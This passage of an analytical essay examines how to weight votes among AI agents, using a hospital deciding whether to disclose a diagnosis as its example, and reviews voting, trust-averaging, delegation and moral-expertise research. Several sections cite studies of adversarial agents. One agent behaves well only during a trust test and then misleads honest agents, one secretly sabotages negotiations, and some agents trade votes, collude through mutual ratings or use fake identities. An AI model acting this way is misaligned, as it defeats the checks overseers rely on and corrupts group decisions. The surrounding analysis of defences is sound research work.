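*Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that accuracy always has this staircase shape when the scores vary and the true competences stay fixed. Its numerical examples also suggest that overestimating an agent usually does more harm than underestimating one. The same is true of the hospital's agents. If the hospital scores one of the 0.9 agents at 0.6, the other 0.9 agent decides every case alone, and accuracy falls only to 90%. Capping all scores at 0.95 would reduce the loss from the 0.99 mistake to less than one percentage point.

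The main results of Bai and colleagues are more reassuring, but they require unbiased scores. Agents with a score of 0.7, for example, must be right 70% of the time on average, though some may be better and others worse. If the agents also err independently, the accuracy that the hospital calculates from its scores is the accuracy it will get on average. Using scores instead of true competences then costs at most

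(1 − *A*) × (1 − product of (1 − *δ*/(2(1 − *s*))) over all agents).

Here *A* is the accuracy calculated from the scores, *s* is an agent's score, and *δ* is the largest possible error in that score. If the hospital's five scores are all within 0.05 of their true values, the loss is at most 3.9 points.

The 0.99 mistake is consistent with this result, which holds only when scores are unbiased. Scores of 0.99 would be unbiased only if, for every agent with that score whose true accuracy is 0.6, at least 39 others with that score never erred. A hospital that tries out thirty agents and keeps the top scorers also breaks the condition, since some of them reached the top by luck. Bai and colleagues leave biased scores to future work, but bias seems more realistic for agents that a hospital picks by their test results.

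### Updating after each error

A hospital can also start without a test and learn the weights as cases come in. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992), every voter starts with a weight of 1. The group chooses the option with more weight behind it and then learns the right answer. If the group was wrong, the algorithm multiplies the weight of every voter that was wrong by a fixed number β, at least 0 and less than 1. If β is 0.5, those voters lose half their weight.

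The method comes with a guarantee that assumes nothing about probabilities or independence. Whenever the group errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the new total is at most (1 + β)/2 times the old one. After *M* group errors, *n* voters therefore have a total weight of at most *n* × ((1 + β)/2)ᴹ. The best voter, with *m* errors, still has a weight of at least βᵐ, which cannot exceed the total. Solving for *M* gives

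*M* ≤ (ln *n* + *m* × ln(1/β)) ÷ ln(2/(1 + β)).

If the best of five agents makes 10 errors and β is 0.5, the group makes at most 29 errors. This limit holds even if the agents are copies that share errors, but it is a fairly weak guarantee because it allows the group nearly three times as many errors as the best agent.

In practice the group would usually do much better, though still worse than with good log-odds weights. Suppose the program penalises every error, even when the group gets the case right (the same bound holds). After 100 cases, a 0.9 agent has made about 10 errors and a 0.6 agent about 40, so with β = 0.5 the 0.9 agent has about a billion times the weight. Even if the two stronger agents differ only by chance, with 8 errors and 12, one has 16 times the weight of the other. The group ends up following one agent, which is right 90% of the time, and loses the benefit of combining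 all five.

Littlestone and Warmuth also describe a variant in which the program stops cutting a weight once that weight is a small enough share of the total. An agent that improves, perhaps because its vendor has updated it, can then recover its influence fairly quickly.

*Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (Haghtalab, Noothigattu and Procaccia, 2017) extends this approach to voters who rank several options, under any voting rule that treats voters of equal weight alike. The goal is to shrink the average regret per decision to zero, where regret is the group's total loss minus that of the best single voter in hindsight. For each decision, the basic method gives all the weight to one voter drawn at random. A voter's chance of selection is proportional to e^(−η × its past losses), where η sets the speed of learning.

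If the group later learns how good every option was, its regret after *T* decisions grows no faster than √(*T* ln *n*). The hospital would learn less, because once it has told the family, it can't observe what would have happened if it had stayed silent. In that case the method uses estimated losses, and regret is at most √(2*Tn* ln *n*). If the worst possible outcome counts as a loss of 1, five agents would average at most 0.13 regret per decision over 1,000 decisions, and 0.013 over 100,000.

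The guarantee requires a random draw, though designers can move it from the weights to the voting rule. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that if neither involves chance, no weighting scheme can guarantee vanishing regret under any reasonable voting rule. An opponent who knows the weights can set one agent against the other four, work out which side will win, and make that side wrong. The group then errs every time, while the best of the five agents errs at most 80% of the time.

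Hospital cases aren't chosen by an opponent like that, so the theorem doesn't imply that ordinary weights will fail. But the guarantee requires a lottery among agents, and a patient would have good reason to object if a lottery determined whether the family learned the diagnosis, even if its average results were excellent.

### Estimating without known answers

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates both the right answers and the voters' error rates from a record of who voted for what, without being given any right answers. The method, which uses expectation-maximisation, can start by treating the majority's answers as provisionally right and counting how often each voter departs from them. It then uses these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, re-estimates the error rates from the new probabilities, and repeats until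 the figures stop changing.

The method outputs a probability for each answer and a set of error rates for each voter. Dietrich's formula for biased voters requires these figures. Researchers have applied related methods to moral dilemmas, where it is less clear what the recovered answers represent.

Beskorovainyi tested Dawid and Skene's method on 1,500 simulated items with 12 simulated voters. Five of the voters were experts, five were mediocre, and two were right half the time or less. With three to seven votes per item, the method recovered the right answer six to seven percentage points more often than a simple majority. The simulated voters erred independently, as the method assumes, but language models' errors are often correlated.

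### When agreement counts as accuracy

Beskorovainyi also describes a much simpler rule from a working system for price statistics, in which people vote on whether a product belongs to a category. Every voter starts with a weight of 1. A voter who agrees with the weighted consensus gains 0.1, up to a cap of 2, and a voter who disagrees loses 0.1, down to zero. Ten agreements in a row therefore double a new voter's weight, and ten disagreements in a row reduce it to zero, even if the consensus was wrong.

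In the simulation, this rule barely improved on a simple majority. A voter's weight rises to the cap if they agree with the consensus more than half the time, so experts and mediocre voters both ended with a median weight of 2. With three votes per item, the consensus was wrong on a fifth of the items, and even the two worst voters ended near 1.9, so the weighted vote worked like a simple majority. With seven votes per item, the worst voters fell to 0.4, and the rule beat a simple majority by about two points. Beskorovainyi accepts that a simple score for each voter is useful for audits, but rejects it as a way to get the most accurate labels.

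Shared errors make the problem worse. Suppose the hospital adopts this rule, and its three weaker agents are copies of one model. They outvote the stronger agents 3 to 2 in the first case, so their answer becomes the consensus. After ten cases the copies have a combined weight of 6, while the stronger agents can never have more than 4. The copies therefore decide every case, just as they do under equal voting, and the group is right 60% of the time. The copies would still appear to have an excellent track record, because they have never disagreed with the consensus.

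Beskorovainyi's system has a loop of this kind. Once a model trained on the voters' labels passes a quality check, it joins the vote with the same starting weight, and it may then reinforce its own errors. Beskorovainyi suggests keeping the model's weight below the cap and reserving a fixed share of items for people alone, but did not test either measure.

### Mulligan's Q procedure

Mulligan rejects using an exam to measure citizens' competence because nobody has a good account of what it should contain. He proposes Q, a procedure that Baharad and colleagues developed in 2011 and 2012. It works much like Dawid and Skene's method, but estimates a single competence for each voter. The electoral authority assigns provisional competences and uses them, with the voting records, to calculate how likely each past choice was to be right. It then finds the competences that best fit those probabilities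 and repeats the process with them. The intuition is that a voter who stood alone against 120 million others was probably wrong, whereas being on the losing side of a very close vote is little evidence of anyone's competence.

Mulligan simulates 11 elections with seven voters whose competences range from 0.25 to 0.9. Equal votes get six elections right. Weights from Q get all 11 right without using any information about which options were correct. This test favors Q because the weights were estimated from the same 11 elections. The best voter happened to be right every time, so Q's estimate of that voter's competence was 0.99 instead of 0.9. Even so, a calculation from the true competences shows that these weights would get 91.4% of new elections right, compared with 63.9% for equal votes and 92.8% for ideal weights.

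Mulligan considers the worry that an early wrong decision could lead to more, as bad voters gain weight. Q offers some protection because it re-estimates all past elections together, whereas the labelling rule never revisits an old consensus. However, voting records alone are not enough to distinguish a group of good voters from one in which everyone's competence *p* is replaced by 1 − *p* and all the right answers are reversed. Q therefore assumes that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong. Mulligan replies that systematic failure would occur only if this weak assumption were false or very nearly false.

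That reply depends on independent votes. With three copies among its five agents, the hospital easily meets Mulligan's condition, since the agents are unanimously right in 48.6% of cases and unanimously wrong in 0.4%. Suppose Q has a long record and starts every agent at 0.6. Because the three copies outvote the two stronger agents, the first round raises the copies to 0.77 and the stronger agents only to 0.65. The estimates are 0.96 and 0.61 after the second round and settle near 1 and 0.58, so the copies again decide every case. The 0.58 is how often a stronger agent agrees with the copies.

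Mulligan excludes electorates whose votes merely follow a despot's, because those votes add no information, but nothing in Q detects such votes. A hospital that knows it has three copies can merge them into one voter before running the procedure. Partly shared errors, like those Kohli found among models from different developers, are much harder to remove.

### Stated confidence

An agent's own stated probability can also set its weight, but only if the agent is calibrated. To correct an overconfident agent, the hospital looks up past cases in which the agent reported 0.95 and counts how often it was right. If the agent was right 75% of the time, the hospital treats the next 0.95 as 0.75, and the weight falls from 2.944 to 1.099. For this correction, the hospital needs enough past cases with known answers at each level of confidence.

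*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence weights without such a correction. Three language models discussed multiple-choice questions and gave a probability for every option. A model got more weight on a question when it concentrated its probability on fewer options. Compared with equal weights, this changed accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on average. The models had already seen each other's answers and confidence over several rounds, which may have left little for the weights to add.

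### Deciding when to act

Wang and colleagues were more interested in whether a panel should act on its answer. They used conformal prediction, which turns the panel's probabilities into a shortlist of options. The panel's probability for an option is the average of its members' probabilities. A designer can weight this average, but the main results use equal weights.

To set the threshold, the researchers ran the panel on *n* questions with known answers. For each question they recorded a score of 1 minus the probability the panel gave the right answer, so a high score means the panel was badly wrong. They sorted the scores from lowest to highest and took the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of misses they were willing to accept. If that score is *q*, the shortlist for a new question contains every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

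With 99 test questions and α = 0.05, *q* is the 95th score. If *q* is 0.8, every option with a probability of at least 0.2 stays on the list. A hospital panel that gives 0.85 to staying silent and 0.15 to telling the family would then stay silent. If the figures were 0.7 and 0.3, both options would stay on the list, and a person would decide. When no option reaches the threshold, the case goes to full manual review.

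As long as new questions resemble the test questions, the shortlist contains the right answer at least 95% of the time on average, however poorly calibrated the agents are. This guarantee applies to all shortlists together, so accuracy could be below 95% on the shortlists with a single option, which are the ones the system acts on.

The panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B discussed each question for four rounds. By the end, the models agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 586 of 4,158 exam questions in eight subjects. They did so on 23.9% of the 1,963 questions on which they had disagreed at first. With α = 0.05, the method would have sent 81.9% of the unanimous errors to a person, because it left more than one option for those questions. It would also have sent 31.9% of the unanimous correct answers.

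Results varied widely between subjects. In law, the system found a single option for only 6.2% of questions, and it was right on 90.0% of those it settled before the last round. Stopping as soon as the models agreed gave the right answer on 67.9%. In mathematics, the system acted on almost every question and caught only 11.4% of the wrong answers that the models all agreed on.

A simpler rule, acting only when the top option had a probability of at least 0.95, did nearly as well. It would have caught 79.4% of the unanimous errors and sent fewer correct answers to a person (26.8%). The conformal method adds the guarantee and the shortlist. The shortlist is useful when it narrows ten options to three, but in a vote on whether to tell the family, a clinician who receives a list with both options learns only that the panel is unsure.

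## Trust: weights that agents assign to one another

If the hospital has too few known answers to score its agents, it can let them rate one another. Trust is the weight one agent gives another's judgment, usually a number between 0 and 1. It need not be mutual, so an agent may give a high weight to another agent that gives it none.

An agent can have the others' trust without deserving it. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) suggests that an artificial agent, which has no motives in the human sense, is morally trustworthy if it is reliably competent at moral decisions and consistently acts on its moral reasons. Ratings from other agents are at best evidence of this. *Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems (extended version)* (2022) proves that, under its assumptions, the legitimate agents in a network eventually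 learn which of the others are trustworthy. Some observe an agent directly, and the rest learn about it from those that do. It is much less clear what an agent would have to observe to find out whether a vote for silence was morally right.

### Repeated averaging

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a way to turn mutual trust into a single group opinion. Each agent divides a total trust of 1 among all the members, including itself. It then replaces its opinion with the average of everyone's opinions, weighted by its trust in them. The agents repeat this until their opinions stop changing.

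Suppose three agents, X, Y and Z, trust one another as follows:

| | Trust in X | Trust in Y | Trust in Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

X's opinion of the probability that the hospital should stay silent starts at 0.9, Y's at 0.6 and Z's at 0.3. After one round, X's opinion is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, and Y's and Z's are both 0.66. After three rounds, the opinions are 0.704, 0.696 and 0.700, and they settle at 0.7.

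The final opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and the weights depend only on the trust matrix. An agent's settled weight is the sum of the trust it receives from each member, including itself, multiplied by that member's own settled weight. For Z this gives *w* = 0.1 × (1 − *w*) + 0.2 × *w*, so *w* = 1/9. X and Y are in symmetrical positions, so each gets 4/9. The group's opinion is 4/9 × 0.9 + 4/9 × 0.6 + 1/9 × 0.3 = 0.7.

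Now suppose X and Y stop trusting Z and each add the spare 0.1 to their trust in themselves. Z's weight falls to zero, X and Y get one half each, and the group settles at 0.75, including Z, because it still listens to the others. *Trust-based Multiagent Consensus For Weightings Aggregation* (Yun and Croitoru, 2020) gives the general rule. If opinions don't cycle forever and the network has exactly one closed group, whose members are all linked by trust and trust nobody outside it, then everyone in that group has some influence and everyone else has none. In the paper's example, four drones watch a roundabout, and the one with a blocked view gets a weight of zero because no other drone trusts it.

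A small change can also give one agent control. If X alone stops trusting Z, X's weight rises to 28/55, or 51%. Yun and Croitoru prove that when agents divide their support among several options, an agent with more than half the influence can always make its favourite win.

### Must a rational agent accept the result?

The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner went further in *Rational consensus in science and society* (1981), arguing that rational agents who respect one another's judgment must accept the consensus that this procedure produces from their weights. If X gives Z's judgment some weight but refuses to move towards Z's opinion, X is acting as if that weight were zero. The same reasoning applies after every round in which the agents still disagree, so agents who are consistent eventually reach consensus.

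The argument for averaging once seems fairly good, but the argument for repeating it is weaker. After the first round, only 0.06 of Z's opinion of 0.66 comes from its own starting view, and the rest comes from X and Y. When X averages again, it is mostly counting its own view and Y's a second time. A defender can reply that repetition refines the weights, since X should consider how much Y trusts Z. But that uses the same weights for two different skills, judging the case and judging other judges, and an agent may be good at only one.

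On factual questions, even a single round of averaging can be the wrong way to combine evidence. If two independent, well-calibrated agents start from even prior odds and both report a probability of 0.9, Bayes' rule gives combined odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of about 0.988. Averaging gives 0.9, and it can never give more than the highest reported probability.

Critics have also argued that averaging ignores the agents' reasons. If the agents haven't shared all their reasons, they should keep talking. If they have and still disagree, it isn't obvious why they should average instead of leaving the question open. This objection is weaker when the agents must act immediately, or when they want an acceptable compromise rather than a fact, so Lehrer and Wagner's procedure looks more promising for dividing a budget than for making a diagnosis.

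A further difficulty is that an agent gains influence by trusting itself more, whether or not it has earned that influence. If Z raises its trust in itself from 0.2 to 0.9 and gives X and Y 0.05 each, its settled weight rises from 1/9 to 1/2, although X and Y trust it no more than before.

Even if all these objections failed, the argument would bind only the agents who assigned the weights. The patient assigned none, so they can reject the consensus without inconsistency.

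Language models don't seem to behave quite as DeGroot's method predicts either. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* cites a finding that the method describes their discussions poorly, and gets a much better fit from a model in which each agent is also pulled back towards its starting opinion. This model explains between 85% and 98% of the variation in the opinions of six language models over ten rounds. Under it, agents' opinions can stop changing while the agents still disagree.

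### A 2018 design for moral agents

In *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*, Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues (2018) applied averaging to morality. They thought that nobody could prove a machine's morals objectively right, and that it was unfair to demand more of machines than of people. They proposed instead to show that a group of learning agents would converge on shared moral principles. The agents would learn first from examples of human decisions, then from one another.

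In their design, each agent *i* has a current moral position *x*ᵢ, which changes according to a standard equation from the control of robot networks:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = −Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(*t*) × (*x*ᵢ(*t*) − *x*ⱼ(*t*)).

The sum runs over every agent *j* in contact with *i*, and αᵢⱼ is *i*'s trust in *j*. Agent *i* moves towards each of these agents, and moves faster when their positions are farther apart or when *i* trusts the other agent more. If moral positions can't be expressed as numbers and subtracted, each agent broadcasts the situations it faced and what it did, and the others learn from these examples. Agents that are in contact often enough are certain to converge.

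Shaw and colleagues didn't want complete convergence in every case. If two communities have incompatible principles, a compromise may suit neither. They therefore let each agent adjust its trust by Bayes' rule:

new odds on *M* = old odds on *M* × P(*a* | *M*) ÷ P(*a* | not *M*).

Here *a* is something another agent did, and *M* is the hypothesis that this agent is acting morally by the observer's present principles. Suppose an observer that cares a lot about privacy is undecided about a colleague, with P(*M*) = 0.5. The colleague votes to tell the family. If the observer thinks a moral agent would do that with probability 0.2 and an immoral one with probability 0.8, the odds of *M* fall to a quarter of what they were, and P(*M*) drops to 0.2. After a second such vote, it drops to 0.06. The observer lowers αᵢⱼ as P(*M*) falls, and may set it to zero if it decides the colleague is completely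 immoral.

The group can split into clusters if agents stop trusting those who disagree with them. Suppose the hospital's five agents rate the importance of privacy from 0 to 1, with two at 0.9 and three at 0.2. If they all trust one another equally, they converge on 0.48. If each side stops trusting the other, they stay at 0.9 and 0.2. The hospital would have two settled moral views and would still need a voting rule to choose between them.

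Shaw and colleagues did not test this proposal experimentally. As future steps, they listed solving two other problems and then building a multi-agent system to check for convergence.

A more serious problem is that the design leads agents to trust those who agree with them. An agent with bad principles will trust others that share them and ignore a critic who is right. Shaw and colleagues expected training on human data to keep the agents within the range of human morality, but that range includes much cruelty and prejudice. Convergence would help predict what the agents will do, but it would give the patient no reason to think they had agreed on the right thing.

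### Delegated votes

Trust can also determine voting weight directly. In liquid democracy, each voter either casts its vote or gives it to someone it trusts, who may pass it on again. A voter's weight is the number of votes it ends up holding.

In the hospital, five equal votes give the right answer 87.7% of the time. If one of the weaker agents delegates its vote to one of the stronger ones, accuracy rises to 91.8%. Delegating to the same stronger agent is also sensible from a second weaker agent's point of view, but it lowers the group's accuracy from 91.8% to 90%, because the stronger agent then holds three of the five votes and decides everything alone.

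*Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) sets out two requirements for a delegation system, both based on its gain, which is accuracy with delegation minus accuracy with direct voting. The system does no harm if its gain is never much below zero in large groups. It has positive gain if, at every large enough group size, some group gains at least a fixed amount. Kahng and colleagues proved that no "local" system, in which voters choose delegates without seeing who is collecting the votes, can meet both requirements. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) explains that a few popular voters may accumulate so much weight that their mistakes decide the outcome. Kahng and colleagues also designed a non-local system that meets both requirements. AI agents could use such a system because the program that counts their votes can see every delegation. In the hospital,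 a limit of two votes per agent would have kept accuracy at 91.8%.

Other results are less encouraging. *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (2018) treats delegation as a game in which each voter chooses what is best for itself. In the worst stable outcome, voters' average accuracy can be up to 0.5 higher or lower than without delegation. Delegations can also form a loop, and in the model in *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021), the votes in the loop and any votes passed into it are not counted.

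Delegating to more competent agents isn't always best for the group. Caragiannis and Micha constructed a network in which voters gain a lot by delegating to less-informed agents. *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2022) replies that such structures would be a small part of any realistic system with sensible limits. That is a fair point about large electorates, but a panel of five agents could easily consist entirely of one such structure.

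In *Propagational Proxy Voting*, Sakai, Atchade-Adelomou and colleagues (2025) let voters split their votes. A voter might put half of its vote on a proposal, give 30% to one colleague and 20% to another. Each colleague passes on what it receives in the same proportions as its own vote, until all of it has reached a proposal. Delegation loops are then less of a problem, because some of the vote leaves the loop on every pass. They also calculate each voter's total influence, correcting for votes that return to the same voter, so that organisers can see which voters are gaining power. They tried the method with 69 students on a budget question.

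### Agents that rate agents

Delegation requires voters to know whom to trust. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) studies what happens when those who rate the voters are fallible too. In its model, experts vote, and separate judges set the weights of those votes without ever learning the right answers. This resembles a scientific conference, where reviewers vote on papers and senior colleagues decide how much each review should count.

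Each judge rates an expert by how often they agree. If the judge has competence *p*ⱼ, the expert has competence *p*ₑ, and they err independently, they agree with probability *p*ⱼ × *p*ₑ + (1 − *p*ⱼ) × (1 − *p*ₑ). The judge treats this probability as the expert's competence and uses its log-odds as the weight. A judge with a competence of 0.6 would rate the hospital's stronger agents at 0.58 and its weaker ones at 0.52, which gives weights of 0.323 and 0.080. Both weights are much too low, but the group's decisions depend only on their ratio, which is about 4 to 1, so the group still reaches the best possible accuracy of 92.7%.

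Abramowitz and colleagues prove that any judge of this kind with a competence above 0.5 ranks the experts correctly and gives negative weights only to those who are worse than chance. This is often enough for good results, though not always for the best ones. With experts at 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, a judge needs a competence above 0.962 to reproduce the optimal rule, but a judge at 0.6 still gives the right answer 89.8% of the time, compared with 90% under the optimal rule. A judge below 0.5 reverses every weight, and the hospital would then be right only 7.3% of the time.

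Averaging the weights that several imperfect judges assign to an expert can also produce exactly the right weight. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022) prove in *Distributed Weighting of Experts* that this happens if the geometric mean of the judges' estimated odds equals the expert's true odds. For example, an agent with competence 0.9 has odds of 9. If one judge estimates 27 and another estimates 3, the geometric mean is √(27 × 3) = 9, and their errors cancel out. But judges who rate experts by agreement all err in the same direction, because imperfect agreement pulls every estimate towards 0.5, and adding more of these judges can't correct that. In simulations with five experts whose competences ranged from just above 0.5 to almost 1, adding one judge raised accuracy from 89.7% to 93.6%, and ten judges raised it only to 93.7%.

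The experts can also rate one another, without separate judges. A program then calculates their settled weights in the same way as for X, Y and Z. The group's accuracy can depend a lot on how the experts calculate their ratings. Suppose each of the hospital's agents divides its trust among its colleagues in proportion to how often it agrees with them. The two stronger agents agree with each other 82% of the time, a stronger and a weaker one 58%, and two weaker ones 52%. A stronger agent then gets only 1.16 times the weight of a weaker one. The three weaker agents can still outvote the two stronger ones, and accuracy is 87.7%, the same as with equal votes. If the agents use the log-odds of these agreement rates instead, a stronger agent gets about 3.1 times the weight of a weaker one, and accuracy rises to 92.7%.

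All of this assumes that the agents' errors are independent. If the judge were a copy of one of the weaker agents, the two would always agree, so the judge would give that agent infinite weight and the group would be right 60% of the time.

### Trust among language models

Real language models can form accurate ratings and still use them poorly. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated a project with five issues, such as budget and location. A deal needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted the talks to fail, but the other four could always have passed a deal acceptable to all of them. The same agents played 20 games. After each one, they updated private trust scores for one another, and these scores were all they could carry into the next game.

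In the main setting, the honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game, but seeing the scores did not significantly raise the number of deals in any condition. When the agents also received instructions on how to use the scores, Grok-4.1-Fast reached agreement 9 to 23 percentage points more often than without trust. The same instructions produced no significant gain when the scores were random or all equal, so the instructions alone do not explain the improvement. Gemini-2.5-Flash formed the most accurate scores, but its largest gain was smaller, at 16 points.

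The scores affected how agents voted. Among proposals that met a voter's own minimum, agents accepted 46% to 58% of those from colleagues they trusted and 19% to 42% of those from colleagues they distrusted. The distrusted colleague was usually the saboteur. But when Gemini scored its colleagues on a fixed set of criteria, most of the low-trust votes were against honest agents who bargained hard. A hospital agent that often dissents for good reasons could lose influence in the same way.

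In a weighted vote, a program multiplies each vote by the voter's trust score, so trust always has its intended effect. When a model reads the trust score instead, the effect depends on the model and its instructions, which makes the real weights hard to audit.

Agents can also favour those who have voted for them. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), ten open-source models proposed rules for dilemmas in AI regulation, argued for them and voted. A winning proposal earned its author points. In groups of ten different models, agents returned a vote to someone who had just supported them in 16% of possible cases. In groups of five copies of one model, they did so in 45%. Group size explains part of this difference, because random voting would give rates of 10% in the larger groups and 20% in the smaller ones, but 45% is still well above chance.

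The alliances were not very stable. In the mixed groups, agents joined or left the winning side in 39% of successive rounds, and a quarter of all rounds had no winner. How often agents voted for their own proposals varied widely, and Llama 2 did so 87% of the time among copies of itself. Hota and Jokinen describe the voting patterns as trust, but an agent may return a vote because it likes the proposal. Either way, a weight based on votes received would partly measure popularity.

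In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, the system's owner sets the trust scores instead of the agents. The owner bases each score on how accurately an agent answers questions with known answers before it hears from the others. The agents can't see or change their own scores. In one version, the owner asks ten test questions, squares each agent's accuracy (80% becomes a trust score of 0.64) and then freezes the scores. In another, the owner updates the scores on a random fifth of the real questions.

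The researchers counted how often a hostile agent led honest ones to abandon a right answer. Without a defence, this happened in 9% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. The ten test questions reduced this to between 2% and 21%. But when trust was frozen after the test, an agent that behaved well only during the test succeeded in 46% to 95% of cases, worse than with no defence. Adding the random checks reduced this to between 8% and 36%, although three of the five models still did worse against this agent than they had against the simpler one with no defence. Trust in an agent should therefore never become permanent. The defence also needs questions with known answers, which the hospital has for diagnoses but probably not for disclosure decisions.

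### Collusion and fake identities

Agents that rate one another can collude by exchanging high ratings. Suppose the hospital's three weaker agents trust only each other, while the two stronger ones place a little trust in them. Repeated averaging eventually moves all the weight to the three weaker agents, however small that trust is. If the hospital uses these final weights, its vote is right only 64.8% of the time. Agents that think alike may also rate each other highly in good faith, with the same result.

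Fake identities are a similar problem. One operator can run many agents under different names that appear to be independent voters. Under equal voting, each extra name gives the operator another vote, and in liquid democracy the extra names can all delegate to one agent. Repeated averaging is safer in one respect, because an identity that no established agent trusts gets no weight. But if even one established agent trusts a group of fakes that trust only one another, the fakes may end up with all the weight. Fake identities also make bad reputations easy to escape, since an agent with a poor record can return under a new name.

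The hospital can protect itself by giving newcomers little or no weight until they have a record, though this also limits the influence of honest newcomers. It can cap the total weight of one operator's agents, count their ratings of each other once or not at all, and look for groups of agents that trust only each other. Most of these measures require the hospital to know who runs each agent. That is easy if it chose the agents itself, but much harder in an open network, where it would need a reliable register of operators before it could trust any of the ratings.

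## Moral reliability: whether weights in ethics track anything

So far the disclosure question has had a right answer by assumption, and the hospital's agents have had competences of 0.9 and 0.6 at finding it. Without that assumption, weighting agents by their moral reliability needs an argument of its own:

1. Some ethical questions have right answers.
2. Some agents find those answers more often than others.
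3. The people who set the weights can tell which agents these are.
4. Therefore, those agents' votes should count for more.

Each premise is open to doubt. The conclusion also needs a reason to follow a good moral judge instead of simply listening to one.

### Right answers

A. J. Ayer argued in 1949 that moral judgments express attitudes and so cannot be true or false, as Singer (2015) recalls in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*. If Ayer was right, a vote for silence can't be correct, and a competence of 0.9 on the disclosure question means nothing. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, replies that people who gave up on moral truth, and on the idea that some moral beliefs are better justified than others, should stop making moral judgments. Ayer could answer that expressing an attitude still has a point, but a hospital that agreed with him would have no use for moral reliability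 scores.

A more limited doubt is harder to dismiss. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, accepts that some moral verdicts are clearly unreasonable, but argues that reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain complexity, so there is no ground truth to test against outside extreme cases. The hospital would plainly be wrong to give the diagnosis to a relative who wants to use it for blackmail. It is much less clear whether the hospital should override the patient's objection and warn a daughter who may have inherited the disease.

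The premise requires only that some moral questions have right answers, so it survives. But a reliability score may mix questions that have right answers with questions that don't. Suppose the hospital tests its agents on 100 past cases and uses its ethics committee's decisions as the answer key. In 40 cases the answer is clear, and each of the five agents gets 36 of them right. In the other 60, reasonable people could go either way. Two agents share the committee's outlook and each agree with it in 54 of these cases, while the other three each agree in only 24. The first two therefore score 90 out of 100 and the others score 60. The hospital would give each of the first two 5.4 times the weight of each of the others, although all five are equally good at the questions that have right answers.

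### Better judges

In 1940 the philosopher C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong. Singer disagreed in *Moral Experts* (1972). He also disputed Gilbert Ryle's view that knowing right from wrong is a matter of caring about it, so that an honest man is not an expert at anything. Singer replied that honesty is simple only when nothing competes with it. If a wealthy man overpays you, caring about doing right won't settle whether you should tell him or give the money to famine relief.

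Singer then wrote that making such a choice requires gathering information, deciding which of it is relevant, combining it with a moral position, and watching for one's own bias. Someone who knows moral concepts and arguments and has plenty of time should reach a well-founded conclusion more often than someone who lacks both. The same reasoning could apply to AI agents, since one may read a patient's whole file and consider the strongest objections while another answers from a two-line summary.

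But a soundly based conclusion may still be wrong. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet they don't condemn those who fail to save distant children at a similar cost. Singer argues that these beliefs conflict, but he accepts that someone could resolve the conflict by deciding that it isn't wrong to let the child drown. An expert can show that two beliefs conflict, but needs more than skill in argument to show which one to give up.

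Disagreement among experts doesn't settle the matter either. In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, Archard (2011) rejects two familiar arguments against philosophers' expertise: that philosophers disagree too much, and that nobody has a clear way to identify moral experts. In *Moral Expertise*, Jones and Schroeter argue that sceptics focus too much on overall verdicts about what is right, and that moral expertise usually has several strands and covers a limited domain. That seems right, and it counts against giving an agent one moral weight for all purposes. An agent that is good at spotting when a family is pressuring a patient may be poor at dividing scarce beds fairly.

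Judging well also differs from behaving well. Snoswell and colleagues, following the philosopher Julia Driver, distinguish understanding moral reasons from acting on them, and they think language models are far better at understanding them. The hospital's agents only vote, so their understanding matters most, provided they vote for what they judge best.

### Finding them without an answer key

Hills points out that moral experts have no accreditation. She adds that we need only someone with the experience and judgment to be right about the question at hand, not someone who is always right. That may be enough for someone choosing which friend to ask for advice. The hospital, however, needs a number for each agent, and it must compare the agents' votes with some standard to get one.

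*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* compares language models with one another. Chenchen Yuan and colleagues took 42,501 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o-mini condensed each post to about 100 words. Several language models then scored the narrator's behaviour from 0 (immoral) to 1 (acceptable) under five moral theories: justice, virtue, deontology (following rules and duties), utilitarianism (producing the most benefit) and commonsense morality. All of these models are now old.

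The method assumes that, under each theory, the behaviour in a dilemma is either acceptable or not. Each model's scores follow one bell curve for acceptable behaviour and another for unacceptable behaviour, both cut off at 0 and 1. Expectation-maximisation, the approach behind Dawid and Skene's method, estimates the curves and the probability that each act is acceptable. A model has more influence when its two curves are narrow and far apart. The four models in the main experiment had these averages, with standard deviations in brackets:

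| Model | Score when acceptable | Score when unacceptable | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.658 (0.129) | 0.418 (0.140) | × 4.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.546 (0.147) | 0.274 (0.159) | × 4.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.571 (0.143) | 0.373 (0.127) | × 3.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.529 (0.158) | 0.401 (0.135) | × 1.3 |

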